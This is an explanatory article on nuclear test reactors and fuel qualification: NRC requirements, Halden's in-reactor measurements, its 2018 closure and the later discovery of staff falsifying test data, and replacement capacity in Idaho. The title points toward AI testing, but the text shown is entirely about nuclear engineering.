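# The loss of nuclear test reactors: Halden's closure, the unfunded Versatile Test Reactor and what they mean for testing AI

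## What a test reactor contributes to a safety case

A test reactor is a nuclear reactor that exposes samples of fuel and structural material to neutrons under controlled, measured conditions. Most make no electricity. They are built to produce data, such as how far a fuel pellet swells after years in a core, how hot its centre gets, and at what point the tube around it cracks. Developers of new fuels and reactors need this data to get a licence, and much of it can only come from test reactors.

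The number of test reactors has fallen. Norway closed its Halden reactor in 2018, and the United States planned a new one, the Versatile Test Reactor, but did not fund it. These losses matter mainly to nuclear developers, but they are also a precedent for people now building the means to test AI systems.

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, a process called fission, which also releases neutrons that split more atoms. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant to carry the heat away. Their fuel consists of uranium dioxide pellets stacked inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy. The tube, called the cladding, holds in the fuel and the radioactive products of fission, so a crack in it lets radioactive material into the coolant. This combination of pellet and tube has more than 60 years of operating experience (Alvis,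 2024, *Silicon Carbide Composite Cladding Qualification Test Plan*). A developer who changes the pellet, the tube or the coolant can no longer rely on part of that experience and has to build a new record.

### The applicant's burden

In the United States, a company that wants to build or run a reactor has to show that it is safe, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges the evidence. The main guide to doing this for new fuels is the NRC's *Fuel Qualification for Advanced Reactors* (2022), also known as NUREG-2246. It rests on two requirements in the regulations. An applicant must demonstrate how each safety feature performs, by analysis, test programmes, experience or some mix of these. There must also be enough data to check the analytical tools behind the safety case across normal operation, disturbances and a specified set of accidents. The first requirement alone would let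 an applicant rely on calculation, but the second means that the calculations must have been compared with measurements.

Fuel falls under both requirements because it produces the heat, affects the chain reaction and contains the radioactive material. The term "fuel qualification" does not appear in the regulations, so the NRC staff defined it. Under their definition, fuel is qualified when there is reasonable assurance that fuel made to specification will behave as the safety analysis assumes.

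The rules around this duty are changing quickly. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a set of licensing rules for any type of reactor; the older rules had developed around water-cooled plants. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a much wider overhaul, which would also make it easier to introduce new fuels. An applicant must still demonstrate each design feature by analysis, tests, prototypes or operating experience, over the range of conditions expected in the plant's lifetime, under *§ 53.440 Design requirements* in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR).

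### Measuring exposure

Neutron flux is the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second. Multiplied by time, it gives the total exposure of a sample.

The energy of the neutrons matters as much as their number. Fission releases neutrons at high energy. In a light-water reactor they slow down as they collide with the water, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones do. A fast reactor has no water or graphite to slow its neutrons and uses a coolant such as liquid sodium. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee (NEAC), which advises the US Department of Energy, took 0.1 million electronvolts as the lower limit for a fast neutron when it surveyed what developers wanted from a new test reactor. NEAC (2015) reported that several developers asked for a peak fast flux of at least 10¹⁶ neutrons per square centimetre per second, which was more than any operating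 or proposed facility abroad could offer.

Fast neutrons damage solids by knocking atoms out of position. Engineers express this damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the number of times the average atom has been knocked out of place. Most displaced atoms drop back into a vacant site almost at once. The rest leave gaps and stray atoms in the crystal, and as these gather, a metal can swell, harden and lose its ability to stretch. Engineers calculate dpa from the flux and the neutron energies, so two samples with the same dpa can still differ if one was hotter or took its dose more slowly.

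Burnup measures how much of the fuel has been used, either as energy released per tonne or as the percentage of heavy atoms that have split. At a burnup of 10 atom per cent, one heavy atom in ten has split, releasing roughly 94 gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium at about 200 million electronvolts per fission. A high burnup does not imply a high dpa, which measures damage to the structure around the fuel. In a test reactor with mostly slow neutrons, fuel can reach a high burnup while its cladding receives only a small part of the damage it would in a fast reactor.

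### Why heat, chemistry and radiation go together

A furnace can heat a piece of cladding, a pressure vessel can hold it in hot water, and a particle accelerator can bombard it with ions. These separate tests don't reproduce the way one effect leads to another. Radiation reduces a fuel pellet's ability to conduct heat, so its centre runs hotter and the pellet releases more of the gas that fission creates. The gas raises the pressure inside the cladding and strains its wall, which the coolant may have thinned by corrosion.

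Silicon carbide, for example, is a ceramic that several developers have considered as a replacement for zirconium. According to Alvis, most of the stress in a silicon carbide tube comes from the internal gas pressure and from radiation making the wall swell by different amounts across its thickness. An unirradiated tube at the right temperature and pressure would show none of that swelling. The chemistry of the coolant water can also slowly corrode the tube's surface.

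Test reactors often contain loops, which are separate circuits of pipes that run through the core and carry their own coolant past the sample, so that one reactor can test fuel in water, sodium, helium or molten salt. The developers whom NEAC consulted wanted loops with peak temperatures of 700 to 1,000 °C, each with its own temperature control. They also wanted instruments that take readings while the reactor runs, covering the fuel's temperature, its changes in length and diameter, and the pressure and composition of the gas it releases. These readings show how a rod changed during the test, which a computer model has to reproduce, whereas an examination afterwards shows only the rod's final state.

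Some properties need none of this. Alvis would measure thermal conductivity, thermal expansion and heat capacity on fresh tubes in a laboratory.

### The NRC's framework

NUREG-2246 starts from the goal that the fuel is qualified and divides it into smaller goals until an applicant can support each one with direct evidence. Four elements of this framework matter most.

The first is a manufacturing specification, which covers the fuel's key dimensions, its ingredients and their permitted impurities, and the finished state of the material, such as its microstructure. Small changes in production can alter how fuel fails. In zirconium cladding, for example, the heat treatment affects the point at which the tube breaks during a sudden surge in power. An applicant who changes the manufacturing process may therefore have to show that the old test results still apply.

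The performance envelope comes next. It consists of the temperatures, pressures, power levels, radiation exposure and transients that the fuel has to withstand. It covers normal operation, the disturbances that operators expect during a plant's life, and design-basis accidents, which are rarer events that the plant must be able to survive. These accidents include a loss-of-coolant accident, in which the water cooling the fuel escapes, and a reactivity accident, in which power jumps within a fraction of a second.

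Evaluation models then predict how the fuel will behave inside the envelope. An evaluation model is usually a computer code, but it can be a simple formula if the evidence supports it. The model must represent the fuel's geometry, its material properties and the physical processes that can make it fail, including changes caused by radiation. The applicant compares the model's predictions with measurements and states the size and direction of the error.

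Everything else leans on the experimental data, which the NRC staff call the largest area of review in fuel qualification. They look for data with these qualities:

- The measurements used to check a model should be independent of those used to build it. A model tuned to one set of results will match that set well, and the match gives little idea of its error anywhere else.
- The tests should span the performance envelope. That means long irradiation in realistic conditions, tests at high power and with reduced cooling, power ramps (a quick rise in power to see whether the cladding survives) and accident tests.
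- The test facility should work under a quality assurance programme and use proven methods of measurement, with an analysis of the errors.
- The samples should match the manufacturing specification, and the applicant should account for any difference between the test and a real plant. One such difference is nearly unavoidable, because most test reactors are too small to take full-size fuel.

The staff also recognise that irradiated samples are hard to obtain. An applicant with too few results for proper statistics can use a deliberately pessimistic model or add a penalty to the prediction. The guidance sets no general rule for how large the penalty must be, so applicants have to justify it case by case.

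### Claims beyond the tested range

An applicant may want to run fuel past the highest burnup at which its model has been shown to agree with measurements. By default, NUREG-2246 advises applicants to use a model only where it has been tested. An applicant can justify going further on physical grounds, for instance by showing that the model overestimates the damage. This argument is stronger if the model is based on an understanding of how the material changes than if it is a curve fitted to old results. Gaps in the data within the tested range also need justification, but this is sometimes easy to provide. For example, fuel at low burnup may need no examination if the processes that limit its life have not yet begun.

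An operator can also collect the missing data in an operating reactor. It runs a few rods past the approved limit, traditionally in parts of the core where conditions are mild, and watches for leaks. It can fill the rods with distinctive gas mixtures in order to trace a leak to the rod it came from. The NRC may then want to review the results before it raises the limit for the rest of the fuel.

The NRC's *Metal Fuel Qualification* (2023), written by staff at three national laboratories, provides a worked example. It concerns a uranium-zirconium alloy in steel cladding, the leading fuel for future US fast reactors and the type TerraPower chose for its Natrium plant. Much of the evidence comes from Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a fast reactor that ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. The laboratories concluded that the fuel's behaviour is understood well enough up to a burnup of 10 atom per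 cent that a plant operating within the tested conditions should not need continuous surveillance. Above that burnup, they called for additional monitoring, surveillance and testing, particularly for abnormal transients.

An application can still succeed with a gap in the data if the applicant accepts a lower burnup, wider safety margins or more frequent inspection. Lower burnup means that fuel leaves the core early and yields less energy, and every inspection takes time. The plant bears these losses for as long as the gap remains.

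### From laboratory sample to power reactor

Alvis's plan for silicon carbide cladding, written at Idaho National Laboratory, shows the whole process for one product. Silicon carbide is attractive because it keeps its strength at high temperature and reacts with steam more slowly than zirconium, which could give operators more time in an accident. The table lists the main stages.

| Stage | What it provides | Where it takes place |
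|---|---|---|
| Tests on fresh tubes | Heat conduction, expansion, strength, corrosion in water and steam | Laboratory |
| Small samples in capsules | Strength, swelling and slow deformation (creep) under radiation | Test reactor, then a shielded laboratory |
| Fuelled rods with instruments, often in a loop | Fuel temperature, gas pressure, behaviour of pellet and tube together | Test reactor |
| Power ramps | Permanent strain in the cladding after a quick rise in power | Test reactor |
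| Accident tests | How the rod fails, and whether fuel escapes | Pulsed test reactor; in part, furnaces for irradiated rods |
| Lead test rods and assemblies | Growth, corrosion and gas release in ordinary service | Commercial power reactor |

Solid silicon carbide is brittle, so manufacturers reinforce it with silicon carbide fibres. The composite does not shatter, but laboratory work has already shown its main weakness. Tiny cracks start to form at a strain of about 0.1 per cent and can let gas through. The usual design limit for zirconium cladding is 1 per cent, so the new tube needs its own limit. Alvis would derive it from samples irradiated to the burnup at which the fuel will operate.

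A capsule is a sealed container that holds samples in the core, usually without flowing coolant. It is the simplest way to find out what radiation does to a material. Pure crystalline silicon carbide is already known to change little at doses up to 40 dpa and beyond, many times what cladding receives in a light-water reactor. Those results don't necessarily apply to a finished tube, because the properties of the composite depend heavily on how the manufacturer makes it. The joint that seals the end plug also has to be demonstrated separately. Alvis therefore asks for further tests on complete, irradiated cladding samples to see whether uneven swelling bends or distorts them.

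Rods containing fuel are tested next, because the pellets press on the tube, heat it and fill it with gas. Fuel companies from many countries went to Halden for instrumented tests of this kind. For accident tests, the plan uses the Transient Reactor Test Facility (TREAT) in Idaho, which can deliver a short, intense burst of power. Some of this work can be done without a test reactor. Rapid heating and loading of irradiated fuel segments could help to set the failure limit for a power surge, and furnaces can reproduce parts of a loss-of-coolant accident. Even these methods need irradiated material, which has to come from a reactor.

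The last stage takes place in a commercial plant, where the operator runs a small number of new fuel assemblies, called lead test assemblies, before the fuel enters general use. The operator then measures them in the storage pool and cuts some of them open. Some of the companies that NEAC heard from, including an experienced reactor vendor, asked for a test reactor with room for a small prototype assembly of nine rods, about 5 centimetres across and 1.8 metres long. They thought this would remove the need for lead test assemblies.

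Silicon carbide cladding is meant for light-water reactors, and dozens of those already operate in the United States, so it could be tested there in lead assemblies. Many new fuels lack that option. The developer of a new type of reactor has no existing fleet to use, but still needs data to support its first core before the first plant starts. The NRC staff name test reactors as a place to get that data.

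### Test reactors and demonstration reactors

NEAC distinguished test reactors from demonstration reactors by purpose. A test reactor supplies neutrons for studying fuels, materials and components, which may belong to several technologies. A demonstration reactor reproduces many features of one proposed design, possibly at lower power, to show that the parts work together. The two are easy to confuse because both come before commercial plants and governments often pay for both.

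*A Summary of the Department of Energy's Advanced Demonstration and Test Reactor Options Study* (Petti, Hill and colleagues, 2017) sets separate goals for test reactors and demonstration reactors. It assesses test reactors on flux, the size and number of test positions, the number of independent loops and whether operators can remove a sample without shutting down. It assesses demonstration reactors on whether their safety behaviour, maintenance and manufacturing methods would carry over to a commercial plant. The study also describes four historical steps in bringing a reactor to market: research, a small engineering demonstration, a larger performance demonstration and a first commercial unit. Test reactors matter most in the first step, although they remain useful throughout.

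A demonstration reactor produces safety evidence, and US rules now give that evidence a clearer role. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets a commercial applicant rely on the Department of Energy's or Department of War's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor. The applicant must explain how the earlier work meets the NRC's own requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement.

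For fuel, the value of the new route will depend on how long and how hard the demonstration reactor has run. Two years of smooth operation gives evidence about two years of exposure under the plant's normal conditions. It gives little evidence about fuel at the end of its life, or about the point at which the cladding breaks, because the plant's operators will have tried hard to avoid that point. In a test reactor, operators can deliberately push a single rod until its cladding breaks, inside a container built to hold the debris.

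The older rules also allow an applicant to do part of the testing in a prototype plant, under extra restrictions on its site, equipment or operation. When NUREG-2246 was published in 2022, the NRC had never licensed such a plant.

### Dose and time

How long a test takes depends mainly on the rate at which a reactor does damage. An illustrative example with round numbers, which describe no particular reactor, makes the point. Suppose that a new cladding must withstand 100 dpa. The time required is the dose divided by the annual rate:

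- at 20 dpa a year, 100 ÷ 20 = 5 years;
- at 5 dpa a year, 100 ÷ 5 = 20 years.

These figures are for a reactor that never stops. The companies that NEAC consulted wanted a test reactor to be available more than 85 per cent of the time. At exactly 85 per cent, the 5 years become almost 6 and the 20 years become more than 23. The samples then have to cool before anyone can examine them. If the alloy fails and the developer has to change it, the irradiation has to start again, and two full attempts at the lower rate would take more than 46 years.

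The damage rate in the power plant matters too. Suppose the plant's cladding receives 10 dpa a year and so reaches 100 dpa after ten years. A test at 20 dpa a year reaches that dose in five years and can warn of trouble in advance. A test at 5 dpa a year takes twenty years. If it started on the same day as the plant, the operator would see how the cladding behaves at 100 dpa in the plant ten years before the test could show it.

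Faster irradiation can make a test less representative, because corrosion and creep depend on time as well as dose. A sample that reaches its target dose in five years instead of ten spends only half as long in contact with coolant. Newer methods that use very small fuel specimens to reach a given burnup sooner raise a related problem. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's US trade association, said fuel qualification had historically taken 20 years and welcomed the room that the draft of NUREG-2246 left for such methods. The NRC staff accepted them as a way to understand how fuel behaves. But the staff had found no information on how the altered specimens and conditions might bias the results, and wanted further justification before accelerated tests could replace full-scale ones.

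## What Halden measured and what its closure ended

The Halden Boiling Water Reactor in southern Norway ran from 1958 to 2018. Fuel companies and regulators used it because its staff could measure what was happening inside a fuel rod while the reactor ran, with the rod in water at the temperature, pressure and chemistry of a commercial plant. The reactor was poorly suited to building up radiation damage quickly, because its neutrons were mostly slow and its flux was modest.

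The Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), a non-profit foundation that the Norwegian state set up in 1948, operated the reactor. Much of the work was part of the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme that a group of countries began funding jointly in 1958 under the body that became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Jensen, Wachs and colleagues (2018), in *Post-Halden Reactor Irradiation Testing for ATF*, counted 20 countries and more than 130 organisations in the project. Regulators, fuel companies and power utilities took part. Members committed funding three years at a time and shared the results. Norway, as host, paid about 30 per cent of the programme's cost, according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*.

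The joint programme supplied about 60 per cent of the project's funding. The other 40 per cent came from bilateral contracts, in which one customer paid for a test to meet its own needs. The difference between shared and private work later mattered for both the reactor's finances and the reliability of its data.

The reactor produced up to 25 megawatts of heat, less than 1 per cent as much as a large power reactor. Its coolant was heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. *Capabilities of the Halden Reactor and ATR Modifications* (DeHart, 2021) describes a core with 110 usable positions. Ordinary fuel in 65 to 75 of them kept the chain reaction going, and another 15 to 35 held test rigs. Over its lifetime the reactor held more than 400 test assemblies, with several thousand instrumented rods and material samples.

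Halden's coolant ran at about 235 °C. Most research reactors run below 100 °C, which makes it harder and more expensive to bring a test rod to power-plant conditions. Heavy water at Halden's pressure was still unsuitable for corrosion tests, so IFE ran about ten loops with their own water. A loop that imitated a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, ran at 290 to 340 °C and at least 150 bar, with the same chemicals in the water as a real plant. Other loops imitated boiling water reactors, at 288 °C and 72 bar.

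### Measurements inside a running rod

The most important sensor at Halden was the linear variable differential transformer, which turns a small movement into a voltage. An alternating current in a central coil induces voltages in two outer coils, which engineers wire so that the voltages cancel. A magnetic core sits inside the coils. When the core moves off centre, one voltage exceeds the other, and the difference shows how far it has moved. The same sensor can measure several things, depending on what moves the core:

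- The end of the fuel stack or of the cladding moves it as the fuel or the tube grows longer.
- A small bellows moves it as fission gas raises the pressure inside the rod.
- A metal bar running through the middle of the pellets moves it as the bar heats up and expands, which gives the fuel's average temperature.

A variant measured the rod's diameter with feelers to detect swelling, corrosion and deposits from the water. Thermocouples, whose voltage depends on temperature, directly measured how hot the pellets were at the centre.

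Few instruments can survive the years that fuel takes to reach a high burnup, so from 1991 IFE fitted them to used fuel. Technicians working behind heavy shielding cut a segment from a rod that had run in a commercial plant, drilled a hole down the centre of its pellets, inserted a thermocouple and attached a pressure sensor. They then sealed the segment and put it in the Halden reactor. This let experimenters start measuring fuel at almost any stage of its life. By 2018, the technicians had prepared more than 130 rods in this way.

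In the simpler method, which Jensen and colleagues call "cook-and-look", researchers irradiate the fuel, then take it out and examine it. This can leave the cause of a result unclear. If a rod comes out with high gas pressure, the gas may have escaped from the pellets steadily over three years, or most of it may have escaped in a few hours when the power rose. The final pressure could be the same in both cases, but an operator would need different limits to prevent each one. A pressure sensor and a thermocouple show when the gas escaped and how hot the fuel was at the time.

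Halden's staff could also examine rods partway through a test. They took the rods out into a dry compartment in the reactor hall, measured their shape and the thickness of the oxide layer, replaced or recalibrated faulty sensors, and returned the rods to the core. Jensen and colleagues considered this routine unmatched elsewhere.

The readings still needed interpretation. A temperature in a Halden report was a voltage that software had converted into degrees, sometimes with a correction, and customers had to trust that this was done honestly. High-temperature thermocouples needed correction because neutrons slowly turn their tungsten into other elements, which shifts the voltage. The staff based the correction on separate studies of the metal.

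### Power ramps

A new fuel rod has a narrow gap between the fuel pellets and the cladding, the metal tube that holds them. Over months of operation, the pellets swell and coolant pressure pushes the tube inwards until the two touch. If the operator then raises the power quickly, the pellets heat up, expand more than the tube and stretch it. Iodine and other fission products can attack the stretched metal from the inside, so that it cracks at a strain that clean metal would survive. Engineers call this failure pellet-cladding interaction. To avoid it, operators raise the power slowly after refuelling, which reduces the reactor's output.

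A ramp test shows how cautiously operators must raise power with a given fuel. Experimenters first hold a rod at a steady, fairly low power so that the pellets and tube settle into contact. They then raise the power quickly to a chosen peak, hold it there and watch for a leak. Repeating the test on similar rods with different peaks shows roughly the power at which failures begin. The sensors also show when the pellets grip the tube, because the tube then starts to lengthen with the fuel.

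In *Feasibility of Power Ramp Testing in the Advanced Test Reactor*, Worrall, Oldham and Horman (2023) report that power at Halden typically rose by 100 watts per centimetre of rod (W/cm) each minute, to a peak above 450 W/cm. According to DeHart, a rod in a pressurised water reactor ordinarily produces about 200 W/cm. At Halden's rate of increase, a rod starting at that level would pass 450 W/cm in two and a half minutes.

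Halden could raise the power of a single fuel rod while the rest of the reactor stayed at constant power. A coil of tubing around the rod contained helium-3, a gas that absorbs neutrons strongly. At high pressure, the gas shielded the rod. When the operators lowered the pressure, more neutrons reached the fuel and its power rose.

Other reactors had once done ramp tests too. The R2 reactor at Studsvik in Sweden ran many before it closed, and its technique moved to Halden in 2005. The High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands dismantled its ramp equipment. By 2018 much of the work was concentrated in Norway, though Jensen and colleagues noted that the BR2 reactor in Belgium could still perform some ramps by changing the power of its whole core, and that Russia had kept a full range of facilities for testing light-water reactor fuel. *Conceptual Neutronics Scoping for Ramp Testing in the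 Advanced Test Reactor*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, therefore slightly overstates the effect of Halden's closure when it describes it as the loss of the world's capacity for ramp tests inside a reactor.

### Loss-of-coolant tests

In a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Without water around it, the cladding gets hot and soft, and the gas inside swells it into a balloon that may burst. At high burnup the pellets also tend to crumble, and the fragments can slide down into the balloon or escape through the tear. Regulators need to know how much fuel moves and how much escapes.

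IFE built a special rig for these tests. It placed a single rod in a pressure flask connected to a water loop. The operators drained the water and kept the reactor at low power, so that a little fission in the rod simulated the heat of radioactive decay. An electric heater around the rod simulated the heat from neighbouring rods in a real core. The rig had two or three thermocouples on the cladding, a pressure sensor and a gauge for the cladding's length. Afterwards the staff scanned the rod with gamma rays to see where the fuel had gone.

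Laboratories can also heat used fuel in a furnace, as Studsvik and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee do. But a furnace heats the fuel from outside, while in an accident the fuel itself produces the heat. When fuel fragments collect in a ballooned section of the cladding, their heat is concentrated there. In one Halden test, IFA-650.9, thermocouples recorded the cladding getting hotter as it ballooned and fuel moved into the wider section. A furnace test could show the fragments moving but would miss most of this extra heating.

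For more than a decade before it closed, Halden was the only reactor outside Russia that ran such tests. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Halden Reactor Project*, researchers used the results widely to check computer codes for fuel behaviour and loss-of-coolant accidents, including in international comparisons.

### How the reactor closed

In early 2018 IFE found a faulty valve during a scheduled maintenance inspection. It was the first isolation valve on the water line leaving the reactor vessel, and the reactor could not run without it. World Nuclear News' *Norway considers future of Halden research reactor* reported that suppliers needed 12 to 15 months to deliver a new one, so IFE expected to stay shut until the middle of 2019. The valve fault appears to be separate from a release of radioactive iodine at Halden in October 2016. DeHart connects the two, but plant officials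 at the time blamed the release on a technical failure during fuel handling.

The valve was only one reason the reactor closed. Its operating licence was due to expire in 2020, and IFE had spent a year reviewing whether to apply for another. On 27 June 2018 it announced in *IFE decides to close the Halden Reactor, but continues nuclear research activities* (2018) that its board would not seek a new licence or restart the reactor. IFE had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear operations over seven years, mainly because of weak demand for the reactor, and in 2018 it had depended on extraordinary government funding. The employees' representatives on the board voted against closure.

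An average loss of about €2.6 million a year was modest for IFE, which had a turnover of roughly NOK 1 billion, or about €100 million at the time. The board was mainly concerned that a self-owned foundation could not carry the future financial risk of running a 60-year-old reactor. The government contributed to the cost of managing nuclear waste and decommissioning, but the board could not count on it to share the risk of operating the reactor.

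The joint project did not solve this problem because its members paid for research in three-year programmes, while IFE remained responsible for the reactor. Jensen and colleagues attributed the financial pressure to a decline in bilateral contracts, which had supplied a large part of the income. According to IFE, many countries regarded Halden as a strategic asset. The reactor's survival still depended on the finances of IFE, a single Norwegian foundation.

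The news still surprised many of Halden's users. It leaked before the board had formally decided, which newsinenglish.no, an English-language news site in Norway, called embarrassing. Nuke Power Talk's *The End of an Era* (2018), a blog post written as the reports came in, found no announcement on the website of either the Halden project or the Nuclear Energy Agency. Five years later, Worrall and colleagues still described the shutdown as unexpected. Warning signs had included years of losses and a licence near its end, but customers had planned on the reactor continuing to run.

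Lightbridge, a US company developing a metallic fuel for existing reactors, had planned its first tests at Halden but announced that it would look for sites in the United States instead. The joint project had just begun its programme for 2018 to 2020, and the outage had already disrupted that work and some of the bilateral experiments. IFE had started to irradiate samples of accident-tolerant fuel, designs that include silicon carbide cladding and should give operators more time in an accident. Those tests ended early or never started, and the companies behind them had to find other reactors.

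Several other test reactors closed around the same time. OECD NEA's *NEA Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES)* (2019), which proposed a new international programme to share the remaining facilities, listed OSIRIS in France, JMTR in Japan and NRU in Canada among the recent losses. Each had run for decades. Halden's customers therefore had fewer reactors to turn to.

IFE kept its staff, partly with government money intended to preserve their skills. Research at Halden on how people work in control rooms continued, since it did not need the reactor. On 1 April 2025 IFE handed the reactor to the state's decommissioning agency.

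### The 2018 gap study

Idaho National Laboratory, which runs the largest US test reactors for this kind of work, quickly set out to determine which capabilities had been lost with Halden's closure. It held two workshops in July 2018, the second with IFE, the NRC, US fuel companies, the Nuclear Energy Agency and laboratories in Belgium and the Netherlands. Jensen and colleagues published the final report in December. They assessed which of Halden's capabilities the US programme for accident-tolerant fuel would need and compared them with those of 13 reactors around the world, two of them still unfinished.

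| Type of work | At Halden | Elsewhere in late 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic water loops | About ten | A few reactors, with perhaps half of Halden's capacity between them |
| Ramps and other operating transients | Helium-3 control of a single rod | No equipment in service; BR2 hoped to restore its own |
| LOCA tests in a reactor | Special rig and loop | None outside Russia; several in design |
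| Fitting instruments to used fuel | More than 130 rods | Available or planned at several sites |
| Tests on cladding without fuel | Available | Available at nearly all the reactors surveyed |

The main losses were the loops and the two kinds of test that depended on them, which covered operating transients, such as power ramps, and loss-of-coolant accidents. Samples could still be exposed to neutrons almost anywhere, but there was now a shortage of facilities that could put a complete fuel rod under stress in realistic water conditions.

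Jensen and colleagues thought that two Idaho reactors, the Advanced Test Reactor and the transient reactor TREAT, could together cover nearly every type of test done at Halden if the government paid for new equipment. Matching the number of tests would be harder, even with several reactors sharing the work. Halden's loops could also keep running after a rod had leaked. A loop that must shut down for cleaning after each failure is of limited use for finding out when rods fail.

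They also argued that the greatest loss might be the project's people and structure. Companies could help set the joint research programme and use its results without giving away trade secrets. The NRC could also take part, and it considered the results independent enough to reduce the further testing it needed before approving a new technology. No US programme for existing reactors offered anything comparable.

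Overall, they did not see the closure as a significant threat to the goals of the accident-tolerant fuel programme, although without new investment it could be difficult to show everything the fuels were capable of. They worked for the laboratory that would receive the investment they recommended, but representatives of most of the rival reactors checked the comparison. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accident Tolerant Fuel Tests Move Ahead While Halden Calls a Halt* had been more optimistic in the week of the announcement. By 2021 DeHart, at the same laboratory as Jensen, thought that accident-tolerant fuel had perhaps suffered most from the closure, because the replacement equipment in Idaho would arrive too late to help. The 2018 judgement was based on having new loops by 2022.

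### Altered results

The closure also exposed an old problem. In spring 2019 IFE interviewed employees as part of its reorganisation and planned to move past experimental results into a new database. Some employees then reported that colleagues had tampered with projects years earlier. IFE hired an outside firm, Kvamme Associates, to investigate. The Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (DSA) supervised the case for five years and published its findings in October 2024.

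The investigators examined eight bilateral projects for seven customers in Japan, Canada, the United States and France. They found misconduct in five, affecting four customers, according to DSA's *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024). Some staff altered data, and some changed the experiment itself without telling the customer.

The altered data passed through a program called the Test Fuel Data Bank, which converted the sensors' voltages into degrees or bar. In some projects, staff added a step before this conversion that adjusted the raw signal so that the test appeared to meet the conditions in the contract. Ordinary users of the program could not see this step, and nobody documented it in the usual way. In a project for Mitsubishi, the practice lasted from July 1999 to November 2002. The control room used separate software, which the manipulation did not affect.

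A case from the mid-1990s shows how staff could change the experiment instead. Sneve (2020), a director at DSA, sent the details to the NRC with a summary of the investigation. A customer wanted to study what happens when water enters a cracked fuel rod. The contract called for valves no more than 50 millimetres from the rods, so that water would seep in as it does through a real crack. In the first test, the valves failed within weeks instead of staying shut for about a year. For the second test, staff used ordinary valves in the reactor hall, about 16 metres away. Former insiders said that IFE kept two sets of drawings, one for the customer and one showing what it had built. They thought the new arrangement no longer represented a fuel failure in a commercial plant. DSA later confirmed that IFE had moved a valve without telling the customer and had kept double drawings in at least one case.

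In a project for Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, IFE reversed the direction of flow in a loop. DSA dates this change from 1995 to 2016, whereas IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* places all the misconduct between 1995 and 2003. In 1997, one of the altered set-ups leaked contaminated water, releasing 5.7 per cent of the annual limit for iodine-131, compared with about 0.02 per cent in a normal year. DSA found no sign that IFE had reported the leak.

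The investigators blamed weak internal controls and, above all, financial pressure. IFE was short of money in the early 1990s and depended on large contracts, which it risked losing if a test failed or ran late. In their summary, the investigators described one individual as instrumental. DSA held more people responsible, concluding that some managers at the time had taken part or had known.

The harm this did depends on how the customers used the results, which only they know. Three of the four customers, covering four of the five projects, told IFE that the misconduct had no effect on safety because they had not used the results or had given them little weight. The fourth had not replied when DSA closed its case. One customer asked for further analysis at IFE's expense, and IFE compensated another for the cost of its own inquiry. Bellona (2020), a Norwegian environmental group, had feared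 that reactor operators around the world might have relied on false data. No evidence of an unsafe plant has emerged, but DSA warned that the consequences could have been serious if companies had used the results more widely without checking them against other studies.

The original file of raw signals was intact, so the investigators could remove the hidden adjustment and recover the true measurements. They could not recover the results of a test run with the valve in the wrong position, because the experiment the customer ordered was never done. By 2019 the reactor had closed, so nobody could rerun the test.

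The investigators found no misconduct in the joint OECD project, and attributed this to the project sharing its results openly among member countries. This is plausible because a false reading is harder to hide from many experts who can compare it with their own work. But the investigators interviewed staff, read documents and checked a sample of experiments that resembled the affected ones, which gives thinner evidence than a full audit would.

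### Relying on one reactor

Customers had good reason to use Halden, because IFE had the best instruments and the most experience. But depending on it left them with few ways to check its results. A company that doubted a Halden ramp test could hardly repeat it elsewhere, because other reactors had given up the equipment. Customers could also lose access to their tests, as they did in 2018, and with so much work concentrated at Halden, a financial decision in Norway could interrupt fuel programmes in several countries at once.

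Jensen and colleagues recommended at least two centres, one in North America and one in Europe, so that no single closure could stop a whole type of test. They made this proposal before the misconduct came to light, and were mainly concerned with supply and the cost of shipping radioactive material. But they also wanted to compare fuel from commercial plants with similar fuel from test reactors, and regarded the risk that the results might disagree as "unavoidable and desirable".

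## Replacing Halden's tests in Idaho and Europe

Eight years after Halden closed, other reactors have taken over parts of its work, but the largest gap remains. Idaho National Laboratory wanted new water loops by 2022 and now lists them for 2028. France is building a large test reactor that should enter service in 2032. Accident testing has recovered faster because Idaho already had a suitable reactor and has begun testing fuel from commercial plants in it.

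### New water loops in Idaho

The Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) in Idaho has run since 1967. Its core is only 1.2 metres high, and the fuel winds in a clover-leaf shape around nine test positions, called flux traps, which receive the most neutrons. Operators can run each corner of the core, or lobe, at a different power by turning drums that carry plates of hafnium, which absorbs neutrons.

The US Navy uses most of the water loops in the flux traps. Civilian fuel researchers have one, Loop 2A, which holds about 30 short rods. Jensen and colleagues explained why it could not replace Halden's loops. All the rods share the same water, so customers cannot test different water chemistries at the same time. Instrument wires usually reach only the rods near the top. The water in a flux trap also cannot safely boil, because steam bubbles there increase the chain reaction. The neutron flux is too high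 for many tests, at 2 to 3 × 10¹⁴ neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 1 to 5 × 10¹³ in Halden's loops.

Idaho's solution is to put new loops, called I-Loops, further out, in holes known as I-positions in the ring of beryllium that surrounds the core and reflects neutrons back into it. The flux there is 2 to 9 × 10¹³ neutrons per square centimeter per second, close to Halden's. Changes in an I-position also have little effect on the core, so experimenters can let the water boil or change the power of a single rod without disturbing the rest of the reactor.

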